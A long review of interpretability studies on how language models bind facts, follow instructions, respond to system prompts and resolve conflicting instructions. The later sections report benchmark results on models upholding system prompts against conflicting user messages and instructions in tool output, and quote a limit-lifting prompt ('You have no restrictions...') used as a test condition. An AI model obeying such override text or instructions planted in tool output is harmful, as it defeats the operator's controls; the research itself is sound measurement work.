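With only two drinks, a mark for order is enough. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that order becomes unreliable in longer lists and that models combine it with two other kinds of information. In their example, a prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, then asks what Tim loves. At a layer just before the model retrieves its answer, they replaced the final token's state with the one from another prompt, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and which asks what Ann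 loves. Each of the three kinds of information then leads to a different word, none of which is "tea".

| Mechanism | What the copied state contains | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism, the least intuitive, helps with questions such as "Who loves tea?" Because "Tim" comes before "tea", the state at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, and a search for tea would not match it. The model must first get a pointer to "Tim" from elsewhere. To check that the state they copied held a pointer rather than the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source prompts whose answer did not occur in the destination prompt. The model produced this absent word only when they copied the state one layer later, after retrieval.

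In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour for groups in the middle. Many of the remaining answers there came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the mechanism located middle groups only approximately. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched Gemma-2-2B's answer probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

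### Where binding fails

As the number of pairs grows, models begin to mix them up. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave open models lists of people or things, each with an assigned task, followed by distracting text and a question about one item on the list. They defined capacity as the number of pairs at which recall drops below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy with a single pair. In 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the highest number the researchers could test.

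Capacity tended to grow with size in models of up to 3 billion parameters, but it stayed between 3 and 6 in five Pythia models ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Further training to follow instructions did not change the capacity of OLMo-2-7B, which was 16 at every stage. Most of these models are old and small, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of current frontier models.

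Models sometimes answer wrongly because they fail to use a binding that they have represented. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) trained probes to read the correct task from the final token's state in lists of eight pairs. When the models answered wrongly, the probes were still right about 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the tasks in the list. With six pairs, steering the state towards the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. The method also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, and in a separate test on four small models, even steering towards the known correct answer repaired at most 38 per cent of errors.

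*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found that a model can represent information but be able to use it only for some questions. When Qwen3-32B reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", its states at Bob's tokens also contain Alice's trait, in directions largely separate from those for Bob's own trait. Patching this information about Alice changed the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had almost no effect on its answers about who is tall. For those questions, the model used only the states at Alice's own tokens.

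This limitation causes problems when one word belongs to two bindings. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", the model has to connect "food" with both people, using a different verb for each. Qwen3-32B barely did better than chance at completing statements about who prepared or consumed what, and even much larger open models often failed. Most models were almost perfect when four separate sentences gave the same facts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently on the two-sentence version, so the limitation does not apply to all language models. Bogdan and Lindsey could not examine how these two models overcome it.

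AI agents make similar errors when they act on a user's behalf. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports tests in which models always chose the right tool but sometimes applied it to the wrong thing, for instance by emailing the wrong Alex. However, some of the requests were ambiguous, so lost bindings may not explain these errors.

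## Whether all kinds of instruction share one mechanism

The instructions in the experiments so far mostly call for a single word, like an antonym, a fruit or the first item of a sequence. Many everyday instructions instead constrain the whole response, such as "do not use any commas", "answer in JSON" (a data format that programs can read) or "use at most three sentences". These constraints can accompany almost any request, and developers often put them in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

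Models may have a general internal signal of compliance that is the same whether an instruction concerns commas or sentence counts, or they may use different skills for each kind of instruction. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) argue for separate skills, though they also cite two earlier studies as evidence for a general signal.

Different kinds of instruction might share the way a model represents what an instruction demands, the way it represents whether a response meets that demand, or the components that produce the response. Evidence about one of these doesn't settle whether they share the others, and the three studies don't all measure the same one.

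### A direction that predicts compliance

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for a compliance signal in four models. They gave the models requests with constraints attached and checked whether each response met its constraint. They then trained linear probes to predict whether the response would meet its constraint from the model's state before it wrote anything. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On requests not used in training, the probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88.

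Heo and colleagues call the direction that separates successes from failures the instruction-following dimension. Moving the models' states along it made the models comply more often than random changes did, without lowering response quality.

The dimension that Heo and colleagues found does not carry over to new kinds of instruction. When they tested it on a kind absent from the training data, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. They accept that a "global" dimension may not exist, so their study only weakly supports the view that others cite it for.

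The failure on new kinds of instruction also suggests that the probe may have succeeded on new requests just by recognising the kind of instruction. This would work fairly well if the model follows some kinds more reliably than others, but it wouldn't help when the kind was new. The effect of steering counts against this being the full explanation, as does the finding that the direction was more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how difficult the request or the instruction was. The direction may partly reflect how clearly the model has registered an instruction of a familiar kind.

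### Steering with one vector per constraint

The other study, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built a separate vector for each constraint. They paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same requests plus a constraint, such as that the output must be valid JSON. At a chosen layer, they took the difference between the residual streams at the last token of the two prompts and averaged it over $N$ pairs:

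$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{+} - x_i\right), \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ is the state with the constraint and $x_i$ the state without it. As with function vectors, averaging removes most of what is particular to one prompt. While the model processed a new prompt and wrote its response, the researchers added $c\,u$ to the state at every token position. For format constraints, they chose $c$ to bring the state's level along $u$ to that typical of prompts with the constraint. If the typical level were 12 and the current level were 5, $c$ would be 7.

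The format vectors were tested on 163 prompts from IFEval, a public set of instructions that a program can check, using tuned Phi-3, Gemma 2 and Mistral models with up to 9 billion parameters. When the written constraint was left out of the prompt, the models met it by accident about 10 per cent of the time, and steering with the vectors raised this to about 30 per cent. With the written constraint alone, they met it between 60 and 90 per cent of the time, and adding steering clearly helped two of the four models. The vectors therefore reproduce part of the written instruction's effect, but they are a poor replacement for it.

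Steering did little for the instruction to end a response with a particular sentence, probably because the sentence differs from prompt to prompt and averaging over prompts removes it. The steering vector could at most encode the general requirement to end with a specified sentence, and the model would still have to get the wording from the prompt.

Vectors meant to make a model avoid a word had the opposite effect. When Stolfo and colleagues passed the vector for "do not use the word *fish*" through the model's final matrix, the result favoured "fish". They had more success when they built a vector for including the word and subtracted it. The state at the end of such a prompt apparently represents the banned word prominently, so if the model does avoid the word, later processing must turn that representation into avoidance.

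These results are not evidence for a single compliance signal. In Phi-3, the vectors for "no commas", lowercase and JSON formed separate clusters, while two constraints about capital letters lay close together. Stolfo and colleagues could also steer for two constraints at once by adding each vector at its own layer. Many of the constraints do take the same form, a direction at the last token of the prompt that influences the response, much as function vectors do for one-word tasks. These directions are similar enough in tuned and base Gemma models that vectors from the tuned models improved compliance in the base versions. In the 2B model, the tuned version's vectors worked better than the base version's own.

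### Specialist and general probes

Rocchetti and Ferrara tested the general signal more directly, with nine tasks and three tuned models: Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They trained specialist probes for each task to tell responses that met the instruction from those that did not, and general probes on all nine tasks together. If models represented compliance the same way across tasks, a general probe should do about as well as the specialists. The table gives average accuracy, where guessing would score 0.50.

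| Probe | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Excluding a word | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| JSON format | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Formal or informal register | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Number of words | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Including a word | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Topic | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
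| General | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Rocchetti and Ferrara base their claim that general probes "consistently underperform" specialists on the highest accuracy each probe reaches at any layer. By that measure, the general probe falls short of the specialists in every model. The averages across layers and positions don't show this consistently. The general probe is 4 to 8 points below the mean of the nine specialists, but it beats the topic specialist in all three models, the sentiment specialist in Llama and the toxicity specialist in Qwen. Peak accuracy is the better measure, since the averages include layers and positions where there is little for a probe to detect.

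Even so, a gap at the peak is compatible with a shared signal. A specialist probe can outperform a general one by combining that signal with cues specific to its task, such as the curly brackets of JSON. The gap shows that the specialists use more than any shared signal.

Rocchetti and Ferrara also tested each specialist probe on the other tasks. Most transferred poorly, which is the stronger argument against a common code. One exception was Llama's topic probe, which scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and on excluding a word. They attribute such exceptions to intermediate skills that related tasks share. That is plausible for topic and sentiment, but it is less obvious what skill connects writing about sport with avoiding the word "dog".

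In a third test, they removed the information that one task's probe relied on and measured how much another task's probe suffered. They trained a linear classifier, deleted the direction it used from the states, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell below 55 per cent. The loss for the other probe is

$$\text{drop} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}} - 0.5}$$

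A fall from 0.90 to 0.70, for example, counts as a drop of 0.5, because the probe lost half of its advantage over guessing. Large drops were rare and often went in only one direction. In Llama, the topic probe depended on information from the sentiment and word-exclusion tasks. Removing the information the general probe used had little effect on most specialist probes.

Rocchetti and Ferrara call this causal ablation, but the intervention affects only the probes. They did not have the model generate text from the altered states, so the test shows only which tasks have overlapping information in the model's states.

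The tasks also differed in which layers made compliance readable. Accuracy passed 0.9 within the first layers for the number of characters, the number of words, JSON and excluding a word. It peaked later for including a word, register, sentiment, topic and toxicity. The researchers interpret this as a progression from structure to meaning. But including and excluding a word both require checking whether the word occurs in the response, and compliance became readable early for excluding and later for including. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the example responses were constructed.

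Interventions on the models give more mixed evidence. *Weight Patching* (2026) studied six kinds of IFEval instruction and found the same broad organisation in each, in which some components form a signal from the instruction, others gather it, and later ones act on it. But the most important heads and neurons overlapped little between kinds. Restoring 2,000 neurons located for one instruction usually produced the strongest recovery on that same instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for one-word tasks, with general early stages selecting more specific later ones. Both positions would then be partly right, because the kinds of instruction share a plan of processing that largely separate components carry out.

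### Whether compliance is settled before writing begins

Rocchetti and Ferrara also measured their probes' accuracy at different points in the text. Accuracy was close to 50 per cent at the markers between the prompt and the response. It rose sharply once the response began, stayed between 85 and 95 per cent for most of it, and peaked at its end marker. They conclude that models monitor compliance as they write, and perhaps check the finished response, rather than planning in advance to comply.

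The experiment could not have detected a plan, because the models being tested did not write the responses. The researchers collected a fixed set of responses from four language models and existing texts, then ran each prompt and a response through the model in a single pass. To create examples of failure, they paired prompts with good responses to other versions of the same instruction. For instance, a sentence that correctly met a request for 20 words served as a failed answer to a request for five.

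Suppose researchers pair the prompt "Generate a sentence with 5 words" once with a five-word sentence and once with the 20-word one. The model's state before the response is the same in both cases, but the probe has to predict different labels. If each prompt is paired equally often with a success and a failure, no probe can do better than chance at that point. An accuracy near 50 per cent is therefore no evidence about planning, because even a detailed plan for a five-word sentence would have no bearing on which sentence the researchers supplied.

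The evidence for monitoring is better, but incomplete. While a model reads a response, its states contain information about whether the text fits the instruction. To show that a model monitors its own writing, an experimenter would have to change this information partway through a response and see whether the model then writes something different. The information peaks at the end of the response, but a final check isn't needed to explain this, because the model has read the whole response only at that point.

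Studies that use the models' own responses do find information about a response before it begins. Heo and colleagues trained probes on states from before the first word, and the probes did much better than chance for familiar kinds of instruction. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the same kind of state in four tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. The probes predicted the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, and which answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. Accuracy in predicting the animal, and in predicting whether an answer would be correct, was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

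Dong and colleagues interpret this as planning, but predicting a property of the response isn't enough to show that the model planned it. Their models always chose the most probable next token, so every property of the response was in principle predictable from the prompt. A request for an essay usually gets a longer answer than a request for a date, so a probe that only detects the type of request can predict length to some extent, even if the model doesn't represent a target length.

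How much a probe adds also depends on the baseline it is compared with. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave five ingredients out of its recipes, with no such instruction in the prompt. The best probe used the model's state at the end of the prompt to predict which of the five a recipe would omit, with 83.8 per cent accuracy. But always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient was 77.4 per cent accurate, since the model omitted, for example, heavy cream from 94 per cent of dishes and garlic from only 19 per cent. The probe's 6.4-point gain came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, and might only reflect which dishes call for them.

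Steering offers a more direct test, since changing a model's plan should change its response. But Stolfo and colleagues added their vectors at every token, including those of the response as the model wrote it. Their results are therefore equally consistent with a model that forms a plan at the end of the prompt and one that depends on receiving the constraint again at every word. Adding the vector only at the end of the prompt would help distinguish these possibilities.

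### Length control

An instruction to write exactly five words has to affect every step of the response, because the model must continue until the fifth word and then stop. *How Instruction-Tuning Imparts Length Control* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2025) compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on targets of three to nine words, in English and Italian. In English, the base model's responses were on average 34.8 words too long. The tuned model's average error was −0.07 words, and it was never off by more than one word. In Italian, the average error was 27.3 words for the base model and −0.08 for the tuned model, though the tuned model occasionally overran by as many as 29 words.

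Most of this difference probably has little to do with counting. The base model received prompts such as "This is a sentence with 5 words:", and nothing in its training teaches it to stop after one sentence. It may have written a sentence of the right length and then kept writing, and the extra text counted as error.

To find the components involved, Rocchetti and Ferrara used direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the model's final matrix to see how much it adds to the logit of a given token. They gave each contribution a plus sign if the token was consistent with the target length and a minus sign if it was not, and averaged over the $K$ tokens of the response:

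$$\mathrm{CWA}_C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i\,\mathrm{DLA}_C(t_i)$$

CWA stands for cumulative weighted attribution, $C$ is the component, $t_i$ is the token at step $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 or −1. If the target is three words and the response is "The dog runs fast", $s_i$ is 1 for each of the first three words and −1 for "fast" and the late end marker.

In the tuned model, attention heads had increasingly positive scores from about layer 24 of 32, especially in English. In Italian, the heads had lower scores, but the MLP block in the last layer had a clearly positive score, which Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest may compensate. In the base model, the same late layers often had strongly negative scores. They conclude that tuning specialises the later layers for the task.

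The scores could differ in this way even if no component had changed. A head that adds 2 to the logit of whatever token the model writes, regardless of length, would score 2 on a response of exactly the right length, because every step counts as positive. If the model wrote 40 one-token words when asked for five, 5 steps would count as positive and 35 as negative, and the same head would score −1.5. Late components write almost directly to the output, so their scores would differ most. The difference in scores therefore partly reflects that one model stopped in time and the other did not. Rocchetti and Ferrara acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and propose activating or suppressing the components next.

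Stolfo and colleagues altered the length of responses with a vector derived from instructions such as "The answer should be brief", which mention no number. As they increased its strength from 0 to 40, Phi-3's plot for a film shrank from 324 words to 23. The same vector helped the model keep to stated limits of one to five sentences, so a general tendency towards brevity can produce part of the effect of a numerical limit.

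This mechanism can't do all of it alone, because a model that has to stop after exactly five words needs to track how many it has written. Gandikota and colleagues found a similar record in a vision-language model, where the comma after each item marked the model's position in the list. Attribution scores averaged over a whole response cannot show whether Llama keeps such a record of words.

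## System prompts, conflicting instructions and many instructions at once

A system prompt is given before the user writes anything and applies to everything the user then writes, unlike a five-word limit on a single response. Some standing instructions, such as "respond only in bullet points", affect every answer. Others are conditional, such as an instruction to refuse requests about hacking, which should change an answer only if the user makes such a request.

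### How deeply system prompts change a model's states

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much system prompts change the internal states of 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 20 system prompts, four in each of five categories, and combined each with the same 100 user messages. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of a matrix $X$ be a layer's state at one token of the user's message when there is no system prompt, and let $Y$ hold the states at the same tokens when there is one. After subtracting the average row from each matrix, they computed

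$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In words, take the dot product of every pair of token states, which gives a table of how similar the message's tokens are to one another. Make one table without the system prompt and one with it. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is 1 if the system prompt leaves the pattern of similarities as it was, and lower the more the pattern changes.

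Penetration depth is the share of a model's layers in which CKA, averaged over the 100 messages, is below 0.95. When the prompts were identical, CKA averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The threshold is therefore about 16 standard deviations below that average, not 300 as Usama and Chang state, but the margin is still safe. The table gives averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

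| Category | Example of an instruction | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | speak as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | respond only in bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | be a cardiologist | 26.2% |
| Safety | never give harmful information | 7.3% |
| Minimal | be a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

The gap between persona and safety prompts persists in larger models, at 81.5 against 9.1 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 33.0 against 5.1 per cent in Qwen-2.5-72B. Length doesn't explain it, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts. Penetration over all 20 prompts also varied greatly between models, from 3.6 per cent in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8 per cent in OLMo-2-7B. The steepest fall in CKA came in the first layers of some models and the last layers of others, so it doesn't mark a common stage like the onset that Pola and Balasubramanian located.

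Usama and Chang distinguish between a prompt restructuring a model's computation and the model merely encoding the prompt. They trained probes to identify a system prompt's category from the difference it made to a layer's state. Accuracy averaged 97.8 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for guessing, and stayed above 85 per cent at every layer. They conclude that models register safety instructions but do not deeply act on them. However, the data contained only 19 different prompts, each paired with all 100 messages. Unless the researchers kept some prompts out of the training set entirely, a probe could succeed by learning to recognise the 19 texts rather than their categories.

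To test whether the changes in the states affect behaviour, the researchers gave the models ten coding requests under each system prompt. In the five layers with the lowest CKA, they replaced the states with those from a run without a system prompt, then measured how much the share of output lines that looked like code changed. In 16 of the 17 models, this had a larger effect than the same replacement in the five layers with the highest CKA. In the three largest models, the effect was above 0.42 for the lowest-CKA layers and below 0.03 for the highest-CKA layers. Part of this difference is to be expected, because replacing a state with a similar one usually changes little. The test also measured code rather than refusals, so it provides no evidence about safety prompts in particular.

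### Whether the safety result is about safety

A simpler explanation for the low figure may be that few of the 100 messages called for a refusal. Usama and Chang describe the messages as "domain-general", covering factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and instruction following. They don't print the messages, but nothing in the description suggests that many asked for anything harmful. A model told to speak as a Shakespearean actor has to change every answer, while one told to refuse requests about violence should answer nearly all of these messages as it would without the instruction. When an input doesn't meet an instruction's condition, the model applies the instruction correctly by leaving its computation unchanged.

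The safety category also included the prompt "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." Its CKA values across layers correlated at 0.997 with those of the restrictive prompts, and the researchers infer that both kinds use nearly identical computational pathways. But CKA measures only how much the states change, so two prompts that pushed them in opposite directions by the same amount could have the same profile. Also, neither prompt has much bearing on an ordinary factual question.

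CKA would also miss a safety instruction in the system prompt that worked by adding the same vector to the state at every token of the message. Subtracting the average row removes that vector, so CKA would be exactly 1 however much the vector affected the answer. This mechanism is plausible, because Stolfo and colleagues steered models towards constraints by adding one vector at every token, and Usama and Chang cite evidence that a single direction governs refusals. Usama and Chang's probes could still detect such a shift, so "encoding without restructuring" may describe an instruction that works this way as well as one that the model ignores.

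A fair test would pair each conditional instruction with inputs that meet its condition and closely matched inputs that don't. It would also need conditional instructions unrelated to safety, because models trained to refuse harmful requests may treat a safety prompt as a restatement of what they already do. For example, the test could compare "answer in French" with "if the question mentions an animal, answer in French". If the second instruction barely changed the model's internal states for questions about tax law but changed them a lot for questions about horses, a low average would reflect how rarely the condition applied. The patching test would then have to use inputs that trigger the instruction and measure whether the model carried it out. Without such a test, the low penetration of safety prompts can't explain why people can sometimes get around them.

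### Which instruction wins a conflict

If the system prompt asks for JSON and the user asks for plain prose, the model can't satisfy both. Developers train many models to resolve such conflicts using an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions override the user's, and the user's override any in material returned by a tool, such as a web page. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a finer hierarchy, with developer messages ranked between system and user messages. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to train a model to follow a hierarchy. A second model rewrites half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, and reinforcement learning rewards the model being trained for working out which instruction has priority before it carries out the task.

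McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested how reliably 32 configurations of recent models keep to the ranking in *IH-Benchmark*. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models upheld the system prompt in 84.6 per cent of cases on average. When the request was compatible with it, they passed 96.6 per cent of the tests, so most of the failures come from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the constraint. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1 and Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4. These results date from July 2026, before the current frontier models.

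Compliance varied widely with the type of constraint. Models kept to restrictions on topic and stance in 93.8 per cent of conflicts and obeyed a ban on one tool in 89.5 per cent, but they obeyed a ban on all tools in only 53.2 per cent. On directly conflicting requests, average compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the constraint. If training had made the ranking of instructions work like a fixed rule of precedence, the models shouldn't have needed that reminder. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output, the models upheld the user's requirements in 69.6 per cent of cases; Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 100 per cent and Qwen 3 235B in 5.4 per cent.

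Unlike a user's message, a system prompt comes first, has its own role in the chat format, and usually reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied these differences separately in *Position, Role or Label?*. They gave 14 open-weight models 1,080 scenarios with incompatible instructions, such as five ways of capitalising the same field name, and moved the instructions around the conversation without changing their wording.

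| Model family | How often an operator's instruction, placed first, beat a later one |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 63% and 76% |

These figures count only replies that followed one of the competing instructions. Including replies in which the model took no action lowers the gpt-oss figures to 35 and 51 per cent. When they did act, only the gpt-oss models usually followed the system or developer message. This fits how OpenAI trained them, but they also differ from the Qwen models in other ways.

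Position had a large effect even when both instructions had the same role. When two conflicting instructions shared one user message, the models followed the first 72 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but only 23 to 63 per cent of the time when the instructions came in separate user messages. Their replies hardly ever mentioned that an instruction had been dropped. By a keyword count, at most 2.9 per cent of the replies that resolved a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict or hedged.

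In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible constraints. Every model met the constraints at least 94 per cent of the time when there was no conflict, but under conflict they followed the system prompt between 10 and 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model. As a control, the researchers put both constraints in one user message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt 29 percentage points less often than it followed the first constraint in the control, and the researchers call such models "anti-hierarchy". But the control also removes the boundary between messages. Laddha and colleagues did not test Llama, but in all the models they did test, the first instruction lost much of its advantage when the conflicting instruction was moved to a separate message with the same role. Llama may therefore be favouring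 the latest message rather than discounting the system role.

### What happens inside a model during a conflict

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's state at the last token of the prompt to predict which of two conflicting messages the model would follow. The best probe was 97 per cent accurate on a balanced set. A classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the two messages reached 80 per cent, so the state contains information beyond these surface features. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b were almost as accurate.

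However, the best Llama probe read layer 26 of 32, immediately before the model began its answer. By then the model's internal state probably contains the start of the answer, and an opening curly bracket is enough to show that the answer will be in JSON. The probe shows that the outcome is settled or nearly settled at that point, but it may not detect the process that settled it.

Steering gives better evidence. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of four conflicts (JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word), averaged the four directions and added the average to the state at layer 12. With garbled responses excluded, Llama followed the system prompt in 53.0 per cent of cases, up from 13.2 per cent. At a somewhat lower strength, compliance was 39.5 per cent with the average direction and between 11 and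 26 per cent with each of the four directions alone. The direction that best separated the two outcomes on these conflicts raised compliance only to 15.6 per cent, another case in which an accurate probe is poor for steering.

For lists and greetings, the steering worked whichever of the two constraints was in the system prompt. A vector that only favoured bullets over numbers could not do that, so this one must have made the model rely more on the system prompt's instruction. For JSON and tense, the steering worked in only one of the two arrangements, so the vector may have partly favoured a particular kind of output. The experiment is evidence that one 8-billion-parameter model has a signal for "follow the system prompt" that is general across some conflicts.

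Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied the same Llama model and could read the outcome of a conflict from about layer 10. Zeng also measured how much attention to each constraint's words directly added to the logit of the first output token. In 26 per cent of conflicts between system and user, one constraint raised this logit and the other lowered it. The system's constraint raised it in apparently only 11 per cent of those cases. When the prompt instead attributed one constraint to a large majority of professionals, that constraint prevailed in 72 per cent of the cases where the two had opposite effects. Llama seems to respond more readily to authority claimed in the text than to the authority of the system role. The measure is crude, though, because some of the conflicts were between writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five, and the first token of an answer usually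 can't settle that.

Zeng then tried to strengthen the system prompt's influence by adding a vector, the difference between the average states for majority conflicts and for system–user conflicts. On a question about China's capital, either the system or the user asked for fewer than five words, and the other asked for more than thirty. The vector shortened the answers whichever role had asked for brevity. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction following that ignores roles, but a vector that simply shortens answers would have the same effect.

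### Measuring the load of many instructions

Instructions can also compete without contradicting one another. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier benchmarks, which showed that compliance falls as the number of instructions grows. IFScale, a test from 2025, asks for a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best of 20 models included 68 per cent of the words when given all 500. In ManyIFEval, GPT-4o met a typical requirement 94 per cent of the time when it was the only one and 85 per cent of the time when there were ten. It met all ten in only 21 per cent of answers, which is close to the rate of about 20 per cent expected if each requirement were met independently 85 per cent of the time.

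Such tests can't separate the number of instructions from the difficulty of the task. Five hundred required words are hard to fit into one coherent report, and a length limit makes it harder to write a required number of paragraphs. Kutomanov therefore asks the model to rewrite a text using rules such as "lake -> stone", which means replacing every "lake" with "stone". The text is a random stream of one-syllable nouns without punctuation, ten to a line.

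This works well as a unit of load for several reasons. Each noun is a single token, so a replacement is either right or wrong. No replacement word occurs in the original text or on the left-hand side of another rule, so applying one rule never changes what another requires. The task requires no world knowledge or understanding of the text. A program can compute the correct output, and each occurrence of "lake" is a separate trial with a known position in the text and a rule at a known place in the list.

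The measurements cover 2,958 requests and 642,430 trials, with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. They come from one model, GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, so they can't be compared across models.

### The degradation law

Kutomanov models the log-odds of a correct replacement, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Log-odds of 0 mean 50 per cent and log-odds of 2.94 mean 95 per cent. If $\pi$ is the probability of success, the fitted law is

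$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=18.81+G(v,s)-12.07\left(1-e^{-p/0.67}\right)-0.43\log_2 m-0.041\left(r^{0.74}-1\right)+b$$

Here $m$ is the number of rules, $r$ is the rule's place in the list, and $p$ is the share of distinct words in the text that have a rule. The term $b$ accounts for some requests being harder than others and varies around zero with a variance of 5.90. $G$ depends on the text's length $v$ and the word's position $s$. It combines two limits, and roughly the stricter one applies. Beyond about 274 words, each doubling of the text's length lowers the first limit by 1.60. Each doubling of the word's position lowers the second limit by 2.67, so the second limit becomes the stricter one further into the answer.

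The law makes it possible to compare the costs of different kinds of load, starting from log-odds of 18.81.

| Change | Cost in log-odds |
|---|---|
| A list of 128 rules instead of one | 3.0 |
| The 128th rule in a list instead of the first | 1.4 |
| Every word needs replacing instead of almost none | 9.4 |
| The last word of a 1,000-word text instead of the start of a short one | about 10 |

GPT-4o mini's accuracy depends much less on the number of rules than on how often it has to apply one and how far into its answer it is. Given eight word-replacement rules and a text containing only the eight words to be replaced, it got about half of the replacements right. It got practically all of them right when the text contained 64 different words, eight of which had rules, even though that text was longer.

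The main result of *Instruction Capacity* seems to conflict with this, but it shouldn't be read as the number of instructions GPT-4o mini can follow before it starts to fail. Kutomanov puts the model's capacity at about 37 or 38 rules "at a share of right replacements of 0.95", or 18 to 19 rules when every word needs replacing. This calculation adds up the penalties for every rule's place in the list, whereas in the fitted law only the penalty for its own rule applies to a replacement. Under the favourable conditions for which Kutomanov states the capacity (the start of a short text with few replacements), the law gives the last of 37 rules log-odds of about 16, or practically no errors. Even the last of 128 rules would have a success rate far above 95 per cent. Kutomanov acknowledges that the capacity is not the point at which the success rate of a single replacement falls to 95 per cent.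 It is an index that might be useful for comparing models.

### Losing an instruction and misapplying it

When GPT-4o mini leaves "lake" unchanged, the rule has had no effect on that word, which looks like a lost instruction. If it writes "fish", the replacement from another rule, it has detected that the word needs replacing but mixed up the pairs. This misapplied instruction resembles the binding errors that appear when a prompt assigns many attributes to many people. Kutomanov's scoring counts both errors as wrong replacements, so the fitted law can't show which becomes more common as the load grows.

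The scoring does separate both from copying errors. Sometimes the model dropped or inserted a word within a line and then recovered. In 995 of the 2,958 requests, it lost its place in the text by skipping, merging or adding lines, or by breaking off early. Each doubling of the text's length multiplied the odds of this by about 11, and the odds also rose steeply with the share of words that needed replacing. For a given length and share, the number of rules made no difference. Kutomanov suggests that the model keeps its place by matching the words it has just written against the original, and every replaced word breaks the match. No experiment has tested this explanation.

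Once the model loses its place, later replacements also count as wrong, so some of the apparent drop in accuracy at late positions probably comes from the model losing its place rather than forgetting rules. A long answer can break nearly every instruction in its second half even if the model hasn't forgotten any of them.

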